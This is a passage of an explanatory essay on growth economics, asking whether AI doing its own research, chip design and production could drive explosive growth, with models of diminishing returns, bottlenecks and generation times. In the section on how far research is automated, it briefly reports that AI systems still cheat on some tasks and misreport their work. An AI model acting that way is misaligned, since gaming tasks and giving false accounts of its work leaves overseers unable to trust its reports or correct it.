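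Since the demographic transition, the θ due to births has been near zero, so any β above zero is enough to prevent acceleration. But the number of researchers kept rising in the twentieth century. The ratio of Bloom and colleagues' growth rates for researchers and technology implies a rise of nearly 3 percent in researchers for each 1 percent improvement in technology. This increase came mostly from moving people into research, which cannot continue indefinitely. Even while it lasted, the ratio was below a β of 3.4, which is consistent with the modest slowdown in productivity growth.

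### When population stops growing

When n is zero, λn/β is also zero, so a constant number of researchers keep producing ideas but growth slows toward zero. Starting from 1.5 percent a year with β at 3.4, the growth rate would halve in about 20 years and halve again about 40 years later. Technology would take about 190 years to double, instead of 46 at a steady 1.5 percent.

A shrinking population leads to stagnation, as *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) argues. A formula in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) shows why. If λ is 1 and a constant share of people do research, the level of technology depends only on the total number of years that people have lived. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year will live only as many more person-years as a population that stayed at its present size would live in a century. At that rate of decline, with β at 3.4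 and growth starting at 1.5 percent, technology would never rise more than about 70 percent above its present level. Putting a larger share of people into research would raise this ceiling but not remove it.

### Whether population size still matters

Comparisons between countries remain hard to interpret because ideas cross borders. Jones thinks the best attempt is by Francisco Alcalá and Antonio Ciccone, who allowed for differences in trade and institutions. They found that a 10 percent larger workforce goes with about 2 percent higher output per worker, with a wide margin of error. Jones's earlier estimate with Robert Hall was only 0.5 percent, with a standard error larger than the estimate.

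The resettlement of Germans expelled from eastern Europe after the Second World War was closer to an experiment. The authorities assigned many more of them to some districts than to others. Michael Peters used these assignments in a 2022 study and found that a larger population raised income per head. Eden and Kuruc report his estimate as about 0.5, on a measure closely related to λ/β. They say the main limitation is that the comparison cannot capture global environmental costs, because moving people from one place to another does not change the world's total demand for scarce resources. A comparison of districts would also miss the benefits of ideas that spread freely, since these raise incomes everywhere, so at least part of what Peters measured may be a local advantage such as a larger market.

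Eden and Kuruc's own calculation covers the whole world. In their model, a 1 percent larger population eventually has λ/β percent better technology. They weigh this gain against the loss from sharing fixed resources among more people, which they measure by the share of world income that goes to land, minerals, timber and fossil fuels. They take λ/β to be between 0.2 and 0.5 and the resource share between 0.02 and 0.08. After allowing for the extra capital that a more productive economy builds up, they conclude that 10 percent more people would raise long-run income per head by between 1.7 and 8 percent.

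Whether Kremer's loop accelerates depends on the same comparison. Since θ is one divided by land's share, λθ exceeds β exactly when λ/β exceeds that share. In a farming economy where land earned a third of output, a λ/β of 0.29 fell just short. Today the resource share is about 3 percent, so 0.29 is well above it. Additional people now do more for average income than they did in Malthus's day, but higher income no longer makes the population grow.

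Eden and Kuruc's result depends on the reliability of the estimates of λ/β, which come partly from Bloom and colleagues' data. It also assumes that the resource share stays small. If labour and capital are poor substitutes for natural resources, that share could rise as resources become scarcer. The share has not trended upward since 1970, although the world's population has doubled, and it would have to grow about tenfold to reverse their conclusion.

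Kuruc doubts that the gain makes individual lives any better. A population of 10 billion over one century and a population of 5 billion over two centuries both live a trillion person-years, and if λ is 1, both end with the same technology. The smaller population waits twice as long for each discovery, but half as many people are alive in each year of waiting. A larger population makes both the discoveries and the lives happen sooner, and the average person has access to the same technology as in the smaller population.

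This is exactly true only when λ is 1 and no knowledge is lost. If researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, people do better if their lives are spread over more years. If knowledge decays, they do better living closer together in time, because more of them can use an idea before it is lost. Timing also matters if something like an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, since with a larger population, more people would live and make discoveries before then.

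## What happens when AI does the research

Higher output no longer increases the population, but it still produces more machines. If machines can do research, better technology can once again increase the number of researchers, because companies can spend their income on more computer chips and better software lets each chip do more research.

The software loop works even if nobody builds another chip. Let C be the computing power available for research, and let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research each unit of computing power performs. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

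L = CA

If a data centre runs a thousand copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a way to run on half the computing power, the same data centre can run two thousand. Each 1 percent improvement in software adds 1 percent to the research workforce, so θ is 1. Among early farmers, better technology took generations to produce more people, but more efficient software can add AI researchers on the day it is installed.

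With C fixed, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β. For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, the second takes 0.71 years, and all the doublings together take about 3.4 years. If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because only the number of copies of the same researcher grows. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

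Diminishing returns seem to be much weaker in software than in the economy as a whole, where β is about 3, a value that would rule out acceleration if it applied to software. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report that the computing power needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which implies that λ/β is above 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares published estimates of the ratio, which run from about 0.8 for chess programs to as much as 4. Most of them measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one, which may improve at a different rate.

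### Reinvesting output in machines

Trammell and Korinek also consider technology in the whole economy when AI does all the research but people still do everything else. A 1 percent improvement in technology then raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines, so θ is again 1. With β at about 3, that is far too low for growth to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek find that if population grows by n percent a year, long-run technological growth rises only from n/3 to n/2 percent a year.

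The transition could still be fast. By one estimate, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

θ becomes much larger if AI can also do the work of production, because machines can then build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe labour in such an economy as accumulable, meaning that firms can get more of it by investing, as they already do with buildings and tools. Suppose output is A × K^α, where K includes the machines that replace workers. If the economy reinvests a constant share of its output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises K by 1/(1−α) percent.

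This is Kremer's formula for θ, with machines in place of people and natural resources in place of land. If those resources earn 5 percent of output, θ is 20, well above a β of about 3. Erdil and Besiroglu use a β of 3.1, from the later, published version of the study by Bloom and colleagues. They find that growth is explosive whenever α is above 0.68, so it would still be explosive if fixed resources earned almost a third of output.

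They also argue that growth could become very fast without any new technology. Given their best guess of how much computation a human brain performs, a machine that could replace a worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if society invested about a fifth of its income. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, such growth looks unlikely at the prices they used, but those prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years.

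### How much automation is enough

AI is more likely to take over some research tasks in several fields than all the research in one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore study several fields at once. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips, and higher output pays for more of both.

Their general condition uses a table of numbers, or matrix. For each kind of technology or capital, the matrix records by how many percent its yearly increase rises when each of the others grows by 1 percent. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, a single number for the strength of all the loops together, is above 1. For a simple economy with λ at 1, this works out as

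f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs: f_S in software research, f_H in chip research, f_A in all other research and f_Y in ordinary production. β_S, β_H and β_A measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research. α is the share of output earned by ordinary capital, about a third, and dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy builds up. When AI labour increases by 1 percent, each term gives the percentage by which this eventually raises AI labour again through the corresponding part of the economy. If the terms add up to more than 1, each increase leads to a larger one.

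Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the rest of the economy.

| Where AI does the work | Size of the term at full automation | Share of tasks needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.0 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5.0 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.5 | not enough alone |
| Ordinary production | 1.0 | 100% |
| All of these equally | 7.5 | about 13% |

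Chip research matters most because its β, written β_H, is so low. Trammell and Korinek explain that the workforce behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip efficiency, has grown only a fifth as fast as efficiency, which implies a β_H of about 0.2. If the chip industry also benefited from advances made elsewhere, its own researchers deserve less of the credit and β_H is higher.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. With their values of β, the terms add up to about 1.32, of which software contributes 1 and chips 0.25. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to 0.99, too low for growth to accelerate. Existing estimates are not precise enough to distinguish those two values. The model also has no upper limit on technology. Ord notes that in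 equations of this kind, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, whereas real software and chips may approach physical limits.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Adding up shares of tasks assumes that abundant AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on others. Charles Jones, in work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones and later with Christopher Tonetti, argues that the tasks that are hard to automate will hold back the rest. For example, a laboratory that analyses data instantly still has to wait for someone to collect it.

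The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, more work on one task cannot make up for less on another at all. The sum above corresponds to a σ of 1. Suppose σ is one-half and people must still do a tenth of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour then raises research output at most a hundredfold, partly because all the human researchers can move to the remaining tenth. This would transform research, but the increase happens only once. As research output approaches this ceiling, better software adds less to it, and growth eventually slows.

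Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli derives a condition of this kind for research on AI software. If each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent, the condition is

λμ > (1 − σ)β

When σ is one-half, halving the share of tasks done by humans quadruples the ceiling on research. The ceiling can keep rising without AI ever performing every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking.

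To estimate how fast it is shrinking, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. At that pace, λμ is about 3.45 times as large as it needs to be, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines its difficulty. A short task that requires rare judgement, or access to something in the physical world, could take much longer to automate than its length suggests.

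### Many weak researchers and a few strong ones

L = CA implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore distinguishes AI's efficiency, which is how much work it does on tasks it can already perform, from its capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform.

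The cost of running AI and the range of tasks it can do must both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks it cannot do hold research back. If it only takes on more tasks, the same computing power must be spread over more of them. Tadepalli's model still assumes that, within each task, a large amount of adequate work can replace a small amount of excellent work, so it removes only part of the problem.

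The efficiency condition is again that λθ exceeds β. Tadepalli estimates λθ/β at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the uncertain quantities at random, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Knowing how quickly efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing all the other quantities together.

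AI labour may also have advantages over human labour. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Allowing for this raises the estimate of the economy-wide λ/β from about one-third to three-fifths. A company can avoid the decline by running more copies of its best model, which Trammell and Korinek call "copies of Einstein". With λ at 1, β would then be about 1.7 instead of 3. That is still too high for research alone to drive an explosion across the whole economy, but an explosion would need a smaller contribution from investment in machines.

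### Experiments and data

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, with most of the rest going on experiments. If computing power is fixed and every promising idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of AI researchers may do little more than increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

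Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed on whether software alone could cause an explosion. The limited data suggest it could not if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. More efficient software also reduces the compute that some experiments need.

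A related problem is that some improvements help only in large models. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only as long as computing power for training keeps up with them. If that computing power is fixed, progress eventually stops, however many researchers are at work. This would not block the wider economic loop, since higher output could pay for more chips, but that loop is limited by how quickly factories and power stations can be built.

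Data could also run short. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate attempts, check which ones succeed and learn from the results. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Software research is closer to programming than to biology, so its loop could accelerate well before research in most other fields did.

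### The time each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and install a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the "generation time".

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. If AI then takes over, running on the faster computers, it works twice as fast and needs one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter. The total time is

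2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least three months, at most sixteen would fit into four years, and sixteen finite improvements add up to a finite total. Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to infinity.

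Growth can speed up enormously without meeting that condition. If a system starts at 2 and each round adds the square of its current level, it goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806. Its growth rate keeps rising, but it never reaches infinity.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Large training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can also improve an existing model between runs. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the generations, settle at a fast exponential rate when they can get no shorter, and slow as the technology approaches its limits. This argument weakens predictions of a finite-date explosion more than predictions of very rapid change. If AI made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year.

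### How far AI research is automated

The most direct evidence on f_S comes from the AI companies. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's figures, that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code by May, but writing code is only one part of research. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

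Tadepalli used METR's results to estimate μ, the speed at which the human share shrinks. AI time horizons doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. He used the faster pace because it covers the years in which companies have applied AI to research. At the slower pace, λμ would still be about 2.3 times the required value. His other condition, on efficiency, is closer to its threshold, and neither doubling time shows whether it is met.

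The shortage of computing power for experiments matters less if AI chooses experiments well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. If better decisions mean fewer wasted experiments, the same amount of computing power produces more progress.

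Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole software loop, using an index that combines many tests of AI ability. One additional point on the index corresponds to software that is about 15 percent more efficient. They also estimated that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes software about 1 percent more efficient, which means that λ/β is about 1. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

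The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues found for the actual figure was a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. That followed a gain of 16 points, so productivity rose about 9 percent per point. A θ of about 0.6 would produce this result, but acceleration requires more than 1. The staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true θ lower. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think each additional point now adds more to research than it used to.
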